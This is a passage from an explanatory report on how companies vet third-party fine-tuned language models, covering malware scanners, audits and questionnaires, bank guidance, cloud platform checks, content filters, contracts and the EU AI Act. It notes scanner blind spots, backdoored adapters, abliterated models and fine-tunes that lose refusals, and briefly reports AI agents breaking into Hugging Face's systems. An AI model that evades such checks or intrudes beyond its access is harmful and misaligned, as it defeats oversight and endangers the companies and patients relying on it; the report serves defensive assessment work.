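File scanning checks model files for malware or unsafe code but does not test how the model behaves. According to Fogel and colleagues, Hugging Face searches each upload for known malware, checks pickle files for unsafe code, and runs further scans from the security firms Protect AI and JFrog. In a post for the data company Databricks about third-party models, Pamulapati, Wells and colleagues also describe scanning weight files with antivirus software and checking what their pickle files import. They recommend adding a commercial scanner from HiddenLayer that labels a model "safe or unsafe".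 Safe here means free of detected malware and known vulnerabilities, but a reviewer could easily take it to cover the model's answers.

The scanners can miss even the malicious code they are built to detect. Hugging Face's pickle scanner relies on a list of dangerous functions, and ReversingLabs cites research by another firm, Checkmarx, that found other functions that could run code but were not on the list. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) tested four scanners, including two that Hugging Face uses, against 22 ways of loading a pickle-based model. Most of the scanners covered few of the 22.

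*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes an earlier counterfeit model, from March 2026, that gave an attacker remote control of the victim's machine. It had 108 downloads in three days. The table compares it with the other cases.

| Case | Location of the harmful part | Result of scanning |
|---|---|---|
| Fake Qwen2 model, March 2026 | Pickle file | "No issue", or still waiting for a scan |
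| Fake Qwen2 models, autumn 2026 | Python script | Hub scans missed the most popular one |
| JFrog's second model, November 2026 | Python code | No warning from the hub |
| Malspark's five models, November 2026 | Chat template, plus the end of the file in two | No alert from antivirus or pickle scanners |
| Fogel and colleagues' test uploads | Chat template | No warning from the hub |

These cases make the scanners look worse than they are, because researchers have more reason to write about malware that scanners miss than malware they catch. Fogel and colleagues also consider the result for templates a gap in coverage rather than a failure, since none of the hub's scanners was designed to scan them. They reported the problem to Hugging Face and the makers of LM Studio, a program for running models, but neither committed to a fix.

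Scanners also produce many warnings about harmless files. According to The Next Web (2026), Protect AI had examined more than four million models and found unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700, or about 1.3%. That is more than 8,000 times Malspark's rate, mostly because a suspicious file is rarely an attack. Ars Technica (2024) reported that JFrog found roughly 100 suspect models in 2024 and judged only ten "truly malicious". The rest seemed to be harmless demonstrations by researchers and curious users.

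A malware scan doesn't test how a model behaves. The Llama model that lost most of its refusals after training on code could pass all of these checks, because its files contain no malware or unsafe code. So could an abliterated model or an adapter with a backdoor in its weights. A company should still scan what it downloads, since malware that steals passwords can do more immediate damage than a badly judged answer. But the result belongs in the security part of a review, and the model's answers need a separate test.

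Companies that rely on a hub's scans also rely on the hub's own security. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face told Axios that it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models (*Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*, 2026). However, an intruder who did alter public models could reach companies through repositories they already trusted.

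### Harm from a model's changed answers

The victims in these incidents, where there were any, lost passwords, computing time or control of a machine. None of the incidents involved a company being harmed because a fine-tuned model answered a request its parent model would have refused. This doesn't show that such harm is rare, because the methods that uncovered these incidents could not have detected it.

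Malware leaves evidence that outsiders can check, such as a recognisable file or a connection to an attacker's server, whereas a harmful answer is recorded in a company's own log. To find out whether fine-tuning caused the answer, someone would have to give the parent model the same prompt, and a company that bought a finished product may not know which model that was. The company may also prefer to settle a complaint quietly. If 100 companies had one harmful incident each in a year, and each incident had a 1% chance of becoming public, the chance of no public report would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

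But serious harm is probably uncommon. Employees who use a model to summarise contracts rarely ask it for help with a crime, and a company may have filters that stop a bad answer before anyone acts on it. Many fine-tuned models also behave much like their base models.

But the audits of published models showed that changed behaviour is not rare. It is unclear how often a weakened model receives a request that exposes the weakness. This is more likely with a public chatbot, where strangers choose the prompts, than with an internal tool, and more likely still when the fault affects ordinary work. The credit-risk assistant began to justify loan decisions by sex or religion without hostile prompting, and a rejected applicant could not have known that fine-tuning was the reason.

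## What vendor questionnaires, certificates and bank guidance ask for

A company could find a fault like the loan assistant's before its customers do only if someone examines the model's answers. Most supplier reviews start with documents instead. A reviewer in procurement or security collects an audit report, a certificate or two and a completed questionnaire, and approves the supplier if nothing in them looks wrong. Whether these documents are enough for a fine-tuned model depends on what the assessors examined, who gave them the evidence, and whether any of them prompted the exact model file the company will run.

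### SOC 2 and the ISO certificates

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a service supplier's controls, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The supplier writes a description of its system and decides which services the report will cover. The report must address security, and the supplier can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. For a Type I report, the auditor assesses the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type II report, the auditor also checks whether the controls worked over several months, mostly by sampling the supplier's records. For example, the auditor might pick 25 former employees and check how quickly the supplier closed their accounts after they left.

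Processing integrity is the category most relevant to a model's behaviour, because it covers whether a system processes data completely and accurately. An auditor could examine model testing under it. But a supplier can leave this category out of the audit, and the criteria do not specify any test of whether a model refuses the requests it should.

For ISO/IEC 27001, an outside certification body checks whether an organisation has a working system for managing information security, including risk assessments and internal audits. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, takes the same approach to AI. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) calls it a "management system standard" with high-level objectives for governing AI. To be certified, an organisation must decide how it will verify and validate its AI systems, so the auditor may see test results. However, the organisation chooses the tests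 and the pass marks, and the certificate covers how it manages AI, not any one model. A supplier could sell two fine-tunes under the same certificate, one that refuses 80% of harmful requests and one that refuses 14%.

The certificates are still worth having. A supplier with good security is less likely to let an intruder replace its model weights, and one with an organised approach to AI is probably more likely to have tested its models. But a reviewer who wants to know how a particular model behaves has to ask for its test results. According to Bregkou, AIUC-1, a newer certification for AI agents, leaves general IT and cloud security to ISO 27001 and SOC 2.

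### Questionnaires

In a questionnaire, a supplier describes its own controls. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body whose questionnaires many cloud suppliers already complete, released a new version of its AI questionnaire, the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1*, in June 2026. It has 320 questions, such as "Are audit policies reviewed annually?", with space for the supplier to justify its answers and give evidence.

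Suppliers can publish their questionnaire answers in the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR registry. Level 1 of the alliance's AI programme is a self-assessment, and Level 2 requires an outside audit. *STAR Registry Listing for AI Hub* (2025), a Level 1 entry, covers a product that handles policies, claims and billing for insurers, and describes the format as a set of yes/no questions. An entry like this shows buyers that the supplier has answered the questions, but an outsider may not have checked the answers.

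Yes/no answers work well for questions about whether a policy exists, but less well for questions about a model. Suppose a supplier tests its main product thoroughly but does not test the 40 versions it has fine-tuned for individual clients. It could truthfully answer yes to a general question about adversarial testing, and a client using one of those versions would not learn that it was untested.

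Simpler templates have the same problem. In a 50-question assessment from Aona AI, a company that sells AI risk software, the buyer scores each section from 0 to 10 for the "completeness and credibility of vendor responses". The questions include who is accountable for AI governance and whether the supplier publishes model cards. A supplier can therefore score well by writing good answers, and a model card earns credit even if it doesn't mention refusals. Most of the cards in Han and Takahashi's search didn't mention them.

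### What the AI Controls Matrix requires

The questionnaire accompanies the AI Controls Matrix, the alliance's catalogue of controls for AI systems. Version 1.1 has 247 controls in 18 domains, with 13 in the domain on model security. The alliance publishes separate guidelines for different roles, and a firm that distributes fine-tuned models counts as a model provider.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) is the best evidence that vendor assurance takes fine-tuning into account. Under these guidelines, an auditor obtains a complete list of the models that the supplier developed or modified during the audit period and makes sure it includes fine-tuned ones. The auditor then confirms that each model in a representative sample went through adversarial testing, a privacy evaluation and a bias assessment before release. For models that can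 act as agents, the auditor also evaluates internal safety mechanisms, such as refusal behaviour. A supplier that passed such an audit honestly would have tested at least some of its fine-tuned models.

A buyer still can't assume that the audit covered its own model. If the supplier has 60 fine-tuned models and the auditor samples ten, a particular model has a one in six chance of being included. For models in the sample, the auditor confirms that testing took place but does not have to repeat it. The alliance's examples of adversarial testing are evasion, extraction, poisoning and misuse. Only misuse clearly includes harmful requests, and the guidelines set no minimum number of prompts and no limit on how often a model may comply with harmful ones. The alliance also expects auditors to use their professional judgment to adapt the procedures, so two auditors could accept very different tests.

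None of the 13 model-security controls or the 16 supply-chain controls in these auditing guidelines requires a comparison with the parent model. Some controls in the matrix do require other comparisons:

- Auditors look for a record of what has changed since the previous version. A supplier's first release of a fine-tuned model may have no earlier version of its own, so any safety drift is already in the baseline when version 1.1 comes out.
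- Suppliers check the model against its own model card. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* call for "full model behavior validation" at this point, but a card that leaves out refusals gives the validator nothing to check them against.
- Suppliers compare checksums, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. A match shows that nobody has altered the file since the supplier calculated the first code, including any faults it already had.

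The supplier's model card should also give the source of any third-party model and a log of changes and their impact. A conscientious supplier could read this as a requirement to measure how fine-tuning affects refusals, but another could write "trained on 8,000 clinical conversations; improved tone" and reasonably believe it had complied.

Running the fine-tuned model and its parent through the same safety test lets the buyer see whether the parent's published safety results still apply. It also makes the fine-tuned model's result easier to interpret. A supplier could instead test the fine-tuned model alone and reject it if it answered too many harmful requests, but there is no agreed limit, and the audits of published models showed how much a score depends on the judge.

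The table summarises the main documents.

| Document | What it covers | Who supplies the evidence | Does anyone have to test the delivered model's answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | Whether the supplier's controls worked over a period | The supplier; an accountant samples its records | No |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | The supplier's system for managing information security | The supplier; a certification body audits it | No |
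| ISO/IEC 42001 | The supplier's system for managing AI | The supplier; a certification body audits it | The supplier sets its own tests, which may not cover refusals |
| AI-CAIQ, Level 1 | The supplier's answers about its controls | The supplier | No outsider does |
| Audit using the AI Controls Matrix | Controls, with test records for a sample of models | The supplier; an auditor checks the records | The supplier does, but the auditor may not look at that model |

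### What the matrix leaves to the buyer

The Cloud Security Alliance doesn't want customers to rely only on their suppliers' audits. Auditors following its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) check that the customer commissions independent assessments of its own use of AI, and that its regular tests of AI applications include abuse cases and adversarial scenarios. But the customer relies mostly on documents to assess the security of the model itself. It reviews contracts, certificates and audit reports, and requests model cards and logs of model changes. The alliance also recommends reading the supplier's adversarial testing reports and insisting on documented evidence rather than accepting the supplier's word.

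The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* gives the customer a much smaller role. It marks the controls for scanning model files, checking model documentation and analysing adversarial attacks "Not Applicable". The reason it gives for another control, on making models more robust, is that the customer does not train the model or have access to it.

That is fair for a company that buys a finished chatbot, but wrong for one that has downloaded the model's weights. Such a company is closer to what the alliance calls an application provider, even if only its employees use the model. If it classes itself as a customer because it only uses the model, it could skip the controls it most needs.

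### When the publisher is an anonymous account

A questionnaire is useful only if someone answers it. OpenAI has had an entry in the STAR registry since April 2024, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for OpenAI* (2024). The owner of an anonymous Hugging Face account has no reason to answer 320 questions for an unknown company that hasn't paid for the model. The supply-chain controls are also a poor fit for models from such accounts, because they depend on a service agreement with terms on security, changes and the right to audit.

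The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* covers companies that use someone else's model without modifying it. The auditor confirms that the model came from a trusted source and looks for a check of its digital signature or checksum, "if provided", and for a security scan. The auditor repeats these steps, none of which involves the model's answers, at least once a year or when the company adopts a new model.

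A separate control for open models comes closest to filling the gap. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*, the company assesses the source's trustworthiness and the model's lineage, attacks the model with automated tools, observes its behaviour in an isolated environment, and judges the results against risk thresholds set in advance. A reviewer could easily include harmful requests in these tests, but their stated purpose is to find vulnerabilities. A security team might therefore look for injection attacks and unexpected network connections without ever asking the model for help with a crime.

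A strict reviewer would reject an anonymous publisher at the first step because nobody can establish that the source is trustworthy. This rule is sensible for avoiding malware and probably reduces the risk of backdoors. It is less useful against safety drift, which honest, well-known publishers can also cause. The AdaptLLM models in Cisco's test came from Microsoft researchers and would have passed any reasonable check of the source.

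Buyers can also use public scorecards, which don't depend on the publisher's cooperation. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) presents a service that aims to provide a scorecard for every AI model. A scorecard helps only if it covers the exact fine-tuned version. One that covers only the parent model leaves the buyer with the same problem as the parent's safety results.

### US bank guidance

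Banks tested the models they bought long before language models existed. From 2011, US banks followed guidance called SR 11-7, which regulators wrote after faulty risk models contributed to the financial crisis. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes the validation of vendor products as an important part of managing model risk. The bank or an outside party can validate a model, generally before its first use. Validation includes understanding the model's design, development data and performance, and checking its results against real outcomes. Benchmarking against other models is one method. When a vendor model is customised for a bank, sound practice includes documenting, justifying and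 evaluating the adjustments.

This would come very close to the missing requirement if it applied to fine-tuned language models, because fine-tuning adjusts an existing model and the parent model is the obvious benchmark. But a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators describe as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still applies to traditional statistical models and other AI.

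Under the exclusion, a statistical model that scores loan applications is within the scope, but a language model that writes the reasons for a loan decision is not. The assistant that began to justify decisions by sex or religion would therefore be excluded. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a fine-tuned language model that only labels messages as safe or hostile, like the adapters in Lelle's experiments, because it classifies messages but started out as a generative model.

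SR 26-2 is not itself enforceable, and the regulators will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Banks still have to manage generative AI despite the exclusion, and the same footnote leaves each bank to choose suitable controls through its own risk management. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, argues that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors such systems. It accepts that SR 11-7 suited language models badly and objects mainly to removing it without a replacement. That criticism seems fair, because an examiner can ask a bank how it tested its chatbot, but neither can use SR 26-2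 to decide whether the test was good enough.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces a planned request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, so more guidance may follow. In the meantime, banks could choose to apply the section on vendor models to their language models, and so could other companies. Other laws place separate duties on those who modify models.

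### How many companies check

Surveys give only a rough idea of how many companies test third-party models before using them. The best-known figure comes from the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, published with the consulting firm Accenture. In it, 64% of respondents said their organisation had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37% a year earlier. Of all respondents, 40% reported periodic reviews, 24% a one-time assessment and 36% no process.

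The forum asked whether the organisation had "a process in place", but not what the process involved. A company could truthfully answer yes if it sent every AI supplier a questionnaire but never ran a test, if staff often skipped the process, or if the process covered purchased software but not models that engineers download. TechRadar's *Businesses are finally taking action to crack down on AI security risks* reported the result as companies "assessing the risks" before they deploy tools, which is broader than the forum's question.

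The sample may also make practice look better than it is. According to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*, the 804 respondents in 92 countries were senior executives, academics, and cybersecurity leaders from civil society and the public sector. People who answer a long survey about cybersecurity probably work for organisations that take it more seriously than most. The rise of 27 points in a year is large, but some of it could come from a change in who responded.

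Probably well below 64% of companies test how a third-party fine-tuned model responds to harmful requests. A company with no process for checking the security of its AI tools is unlikely to have tested whether those tools refuse harmful requests, and many companies with a process probably check only security. The survey data do not support a more precise estimate.

### A fine-tuned medical model passes review

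Suppose a hospital group wants a model to draft replies to patients' messages. It chooses a product from an established software company that has fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on conversations between patients and doctors, and it will run the model on its own machines. The hospital group and the supplier are invented, but the model's scores come from Seth and colleagues, who measured them after training Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 such conversations.

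| Step in the review | What the reviewer receives | Result | What it shows about the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier check | A SOC 2 Type II report and both ISO certificates, all current | Pass | Nothing |
| Questionnaire | "Yes" to adversarial testing before release | Pass | The supplier tests something, but the reviewer doesn't know which model it tested or how that model scored |
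| Model card | The parent's name, a link to its safety results and a medical examination score of 50.6% | Pass | The fine-tuned model knows about as much medicine as its parent, which scored 52.5% |
| File checks | A matching checksum and a clean malware scan | Pass | Nothing |
| Pilot | Doctors' ratings of 200 draft replies to ordinary messages | Pass | The drafts are good when the requests are harmless |
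| Approval | A signed contract and a named person responsible | Approved | Nothing |

Everyone in this review has done their job. The supplier honestly answered "yes" to the question about adversarial testing, because it had tested the finished product with prompt-injection attacks. But the model refuses 57.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, while its parent refuses 87.0%, so it answers more than three times as many of them as its parent does.

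The reviewer sees on the model card that the base model is reputable and has published safety results, and that the medical score has barely changed, and wrongly concludes that fine-tuning left the model much the same. Both facts are accurate, but neither measures the fine-tuned model's refusals.

The pilot is unlikely to correct the mistake. Assume that one patient message in 1,000 contains a request that the model should refuse, and that the model answers such requests as often as it answers those in HarmBench. The chance that a pilot of 200 messages includes at least one harmful answer is

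1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.425)²⁰⁰ ≈ 8%

If the hospital receives 1,000 messages a day, the model will draft about three harmful answers a week, compared with about one from the parent model. Real patients' requests would differ from those in HarmBench, and a doctor who reads every draft would stop many of the bad ones. But the hospital bought the product to save doctors' time, so doctors may read the drafts less carefully as they come to trust it.

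A test with 200 harmful requests would need no more prompts than the pilot. At the HarmBench rates, the fine-tuned model would answer about 85 of them and the parent about 26. The hospital should run this test after the file checks and before the pilot, using the delivered file with its own chat template and standing instructions. If the model did badly, the hospital could return it to the supplier before it received any patient messages.

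## What cloud platforms check and who is responsible in contract and law

The hospital group in that example ran the model on its own machines. On a cloud platform, the provider would have maintained the machines and might have scanned the files, but usually nobody would have measured the model's refusals. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs models for customers through Bedrock and lets them host their own on SageMaker. Microsoft's equivalent is Foundry, and Google's catalogue is Model Garden.

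### File checks

Hosting gives a company some protection. Microsoft runs Foundry's models on its own servers with no live connection to the developers, so an untrustworthy developer doesn't receive the customer's prompts. Microsoft also scans for malware, but only in "high-visibility models", according to its paper *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), and an obscure fine-tune is unlikely to be one. When the scanning began in May 2024, Dang, of the scanner's maker HiddenLayer, noted that it left out customers' own fine-tuned models and models imported directly from Hugging Face. Microsoft may have widened it since.

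Foundry also has a curated collection of Hugging Face models. Hugging Face says Microsoft reviews their licences and screens them for security. Trending models join the collection every week, but popularity is a weak reason to include a model, since a fake OpenAI model carrying malware once reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. The screening should catch malware like that, but it has no obvious way to catch a popular fine-tuned model that no longer refuses harmful requests.

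Google had a similar arrangement, according to its Model Garden documentation in 2025. It scanned model files from featured partners and relied on Hugging Face's scans for models from that company's hub. It blocked models that the scans marked unsafe but let customers deploy those marked suspicious. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that Google's and Microsoft's catalogues had retrieved some hub models by name alone. An attacker who took over an abandoned name could therefore supply different files, so a catalogue listing did not prove a model's origin.

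The published requirements for imported weights mostly concern compatibility. AWS's *Use Custom model import to import a customized open-source model* requires weights in the safetensors format, a configuration file and tokenizer files, with a limit of 200 gigabytes for text models. The safetensors requirement is useful because it excludes pickle files. The only validation described in AWS's *Submit a model import job* is a check that Bedrock supports the model's architecture. AWS may run other checks that it does not describe, but an abliterated Llama would meet all the published requirements, because abliteration changes the values of the weights without changing the architecture.

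As a further safeguard, customers who host a Bedrock marketplace model themselves can't alter the files its provider supplied, according to AWS's *Bring your own endpoint*. This keeps the model the same as the one listed, but doesn't check how that model behaves.

### Platforms that test the fine-tuned model

Microsoft does test some fine-tuned models before customers can use them. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* covers OpenAI models that customers fine-tune on Azure, its cloud service, and names only models from the GPT-4 generation. The process has two stages:

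1. Before training, the service checks the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer learns which categories were responsible.
2. After training, the service holds a simulated conversation with the new model and scores its answers in the same four categories. If the model produces too much harmful content in any of them, the customer can't deploy it.

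When a model fails the check, Microsoft tells the customer to review the training data and resubmit the job, and does not charge for the failed run. Customers cannot change the thresholds.

The second stage, prompting the finished model, matters more because it may reveal faults that a check of the training data would miss. Such a check would have passed the ten harmless-looking examples that made GPT-3.5 Turbo obedient in Qi and colleagues' experiments.

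The test's four categories do not include malware, fraud, economic harm or political campaigning, which were among the weaker areas in Qi and colleagues' fine-tuned models. The test also applies a fixed threshold instead of comparing the model with its parent. If the limit were 10% harmful answers, a model that had gone from 1% to 8% would pass. Microsoft stores only the verdict, "deployable" or "not deployable", so a supplier that fine-tuned a model this way could truthfully tell a buyer that the model had passed, but would have no score to show.

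OpenAI also tests models that customers fine-tune on its own service. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reports that a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 mini failed, although the same dataset and settings had passed before. The dataset consisted of data analysis requests and plans for carrying them out. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent a recurrence. One complaint is weak evidence, but it suggests that the result can depend on when the test ran as well as on the model.

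Neither test helps a company that downloads someone else's fine-tune and imports it, because both apply only to training done inside the service.

AWS's published safeguards for customised models operate mainly during use. When a customer runs a customised Amazon Nova model on SageMaker, AWS may apply classifiers to the inputs and outputs, according to its *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*. If the classifiers find violations, AWS may ask the customer for an explanation and can suspend a customer who doesn't reply. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* adds that AWS keeps all traffic to two recent Claude models for up to 30 days, and flagged traffic to most OpenAI models, but exempts OpenAI's open-weight models. These safeguards are meant to catch customers who break the rules, so a company should not rely on them to check whether a model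 is fit for its job.

### What a content filter can make up for

A content filter is a separate classifier that reads each prompt and answer and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Microsoft's *Default safety policies* describes filters that are on by default for all Foundry Models except audio models. They cover hate and fairness, sexual content, violence, self-harm, protected material and prompt injection, and customers can adjust them for each deployment. A company that runs a hub model on machines it rents through Foundry should confirm that the default filters apply to that deployment.

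On Bedrock, the customer has to create a filter, called a guardrail, and switch it on. Since April 2026, a company has been able to impose one guardrail centrally on all its accounts (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards*, 2026). This is probably Bedrock's most useful control for a large company, because it also applies when a department deploys a model without telling anyone.

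However, the settings need care. The January draft of AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) tells administrators to repeat the setup in every region. It also advises them to ignore tags that let an application submit only part of a prompt to the filter. But the sample policy on the same page honours those tags, so a company that copied it would have let applications leave part of a prompt unfiltered.

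A filter outside the model has one advantage over the refusals inside it, which is that fine-tuning the model does not change the filter. How much it compensates for lost refusals is easy to estimate roughly. Let c be the model's harmful-compliance rate and f the share of harmful answers that the filter stops. The share of harmful requests that still get a harmful answer is

c × (1 − f)

The hospital's model complied with 42.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, and its parent complied with 13%. If a filter stops 80% of harmful answers from either model, harmful answers still get through for 8.5% of requests to the fine-tuned model and 2.6% of requests to the parent. The filtered fine-tuned model is then safer than the unfiltered parent, but less safe than the filtered parent. To match the filtered parent, the fine-tuned model would need a filter that stops about 94% of its harmful answers.

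f won't be the same for both models. The filter would do better than this estimate if many of the requests that a weakened model newly answers are blatant, because those are easy to catch. It would do worse on subjects outside its categories. A filter that looks for violence and self-harm isn't designed to catch a convincing invoice for a fraud. It might also pass a polite letter that refuses a loan because of the applicant's religion, and it cannot stop a backdoored adapter whose only output is the word "harmless". A filter also cannot restore answers that a model has become too cautious to give.

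Filters also belong to a deployment, so copying a model's weights does not copy its filters. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone with access to an open model can trivially disable external safeguards. A company could also lose a filter without any bad intent, for example when an engineer copies a model from Foundry to a cheaper server. Microsoft recommends four layers of mitigation, starting with understanding the model and how its developer fine-tuned it.

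Two customers of the same model can have different safety settings. Since October 2025, companies with an approved business need have been able to adjust Nova's built-in moderation of safety, sensitive content, fairness and security, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025). Some controls, such as those protecting children, stay fixed. A buyer whose supplier builds on Nova therefore needs to ask which moderation settings the supplier uses, as well as which model.

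### What the contracts promise

AWS's *Responsible use* calls the safety of AI models "a shared responsibility" between AWS and its customers, but AWS's contracts assign most of that responsibility to the customer. Under the service terms of May 2026, whatever a customer generates is the customer's own content, and the customer agreement of June 2026 makes customers responsible for their content. AWS provides its services "as is", with no warranty for them or for third-party content, which includes the models on Bedrock developed by other companies.

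Suppose a lender runs the credit-risk assistant from Seth and colleagues' experiment on Bedrock and pays AWS $5,000 a month for it. Rejected applicants sue over decisions that cited their sex or religion, and the lender loses $2 million. Even if the lender could show that AWS had broken the agreement, it could normally recover at most the $60,000 it had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. If the applicants also sued AWS, the lender would have to defend AWS and cover its losses, and no such cap would limit what the lender owed. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms.

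AWS promises to defend customers against claims that the output of its own models infringes someone's intellectual property. Fine-tuning weakens this protection because the promise excludes infringement that would not have happened without the customer's modifications. The promise also excludes claims where the customer failed to enable the available filters. AWS makes no similar promise for harmful or discriminatory answers.

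The seller of other developers' models on Bedrock varies. Anthropic sells its own models, while AWS sells Alibaba's Qwen models and attaches the licences published on Hugging Face, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. Anthropic's Bedrock terms, dated August 2025, also provide the service "as is" and make the customer responsible for judging whether the outputs suit its use.

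SageMaker's catalogue of ready-made models, JumpStart, leaves licence review to the customer, and some of its models require the customer to accept an agreement first. According to AWS's *Model sources and license agreements*, anyone who fine-tunes such a model must accept the agreement, but nobody has to accept it again to deploy the result. If one team fine-tunes the model and another deploys it, the deploying team may never see the terms.

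The table shows the position for each route. "None described" means no check appears in the documentation, although the platform may still run one.

| Route | Document and date | Files scanned | Safety behaviour tested before use | Filter on by default | Who bears the risk of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's own Nova models | AWS terms, May 2026 | Not relevant; AWS made the files | By AWS as the developer | Built-in moderation, which approved customers can adjust | Customer |
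| Partner models on Bedrock | AWS seller terms; Anthropic's dated August 2025 | None described | Left to the developer | No; the customer adds a guardrail | Customer |
| Open models in SageMaker JumpStart | AWS documentation, undated | None described | None described | None described | Customer, under the model's licence |
| Weights imported into Bedrock | AWS documentation, undated | None described; safetensors required | None described | No; the customer adds a guardrail | Customer |
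| Customised Nova models on SageMaker | AWS documentation, undated | None described | None described; AWS may monitor use | Abuse detection, mainly to enforce AWS's rules | Customer |
| OpenAI models fine-tuned on Azure | Microsoft documentation, undated | None described | Yes, in four categories | Yes, adjustable | Mostly the customer |
| Partner and open models in Foundry | Microsoft post, February 2026 | High-visibility models | None described | Yes for Foundry Models; confirm for rented machines | Mostly the customer, under the model's terms |
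| Hub models in Google's Model Garden | Google documentation, 2025 | By Hugging Face; Google blocks those marked unsafe | None described | None described | Mostly the customer, under the model's licence |

In its December 2025 description of Nova 2 Lite, AWS recommends that customers assess any AI service on their own content for each use. This is good advice, and it confirms that AWS doesn't regard its tests as a substitute for customers' own testing.

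### Open-model licences

A company that downloads a model directly has only the licence to rely on. Apache 2.0, one of the most common licences for open models, provides the work "as is", without warranties, and makes the user responsible for deciding whether it is appropriate to use. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 has similar terms. These disclaimers are reasonable for people who give their work away, since few hobbyists would publish a model if they were liable for users' losses.

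Apache 2.0 disclaims warranties, but it expressly allows anyone who redistributes the work to offer one for a fee, on their own behalf. A company buying a product built on an open model under this licence could therefore ask its supplier to warrant that the delivered model will comply with no more than an agreed share of the harmful requests in a named test. Few suppliers will offer this unprompted, but one that has already run the test has little reason to refuse.

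Contracts also can't remove all liability to people who are harmed. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, in products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it can be liable as a manufacturer. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it could help a patient harmed by a defective answer, but not the rejected loan applicants, whose loss is purely financial. Free software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a business that builds such software into its product is not.

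### When the EU AI Act treats a fine-tuner as a provider

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and for high-risk systems, which are products used for purposes such as hiring or credit scoring. Duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

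Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold, which is met when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary model and a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models.

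An ordinary adapter comes nowhere near this. Take a supplier that trains an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 claims letters. Suppose each letter has 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) and training goes through the set three times, for a total of 60 million tokens. A standard estimate of training computation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. For the supplier, this gives

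6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10⁷) ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁸ operations

The true figure is lower, because adapter training skips some of the work for the frozen weights. Meta trained the original on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold is one third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. The supplier would have to do at least 83,000 times as much training to reach it, and more than 11,000 times as much to reach the fallback threshold for ordinary models. Even full fine-tuning on ten billion tokens of specialist text would use one five-hundredth of the 2.4 × 10²³ operations.

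The Commission chose the amount of computation as a rough sign that a modification has significantly changed a model's generality, capabilities or risks. Computation is a poor sign that refusals have changed, because fine-tuning on ten examples can be enough to undo them. A threshold low enough to cover such cases would cover practically every fine-tune.

Even a company that crossed the threshold would not have to carry out adversarial testing unless its model had systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, about 14 times what Meta used for Llama-3.1-8B. Otherwise, the company's duties would cover technical documentation, copyright and a summary of the training data, but only for its modification. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

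### High-risk uses

The rules on high-risk systems matter more to most companies, because they depend on what a system is for and not on how much training it had. A company takes on the duties of a provider if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, meaning that it makes a change which the original provider's assessment did not plan for and which affects compliance or the intended purpose;
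- changes the purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

A bank that adapts a general chatbot to judge whether people can repay loans would be in the last group, even if its adapter took only ten minutes to train. If a bank instead buys a finished credit-scoring system and fine-tunes it in a way the supplier did not plan for, it could be making a substantial modification.

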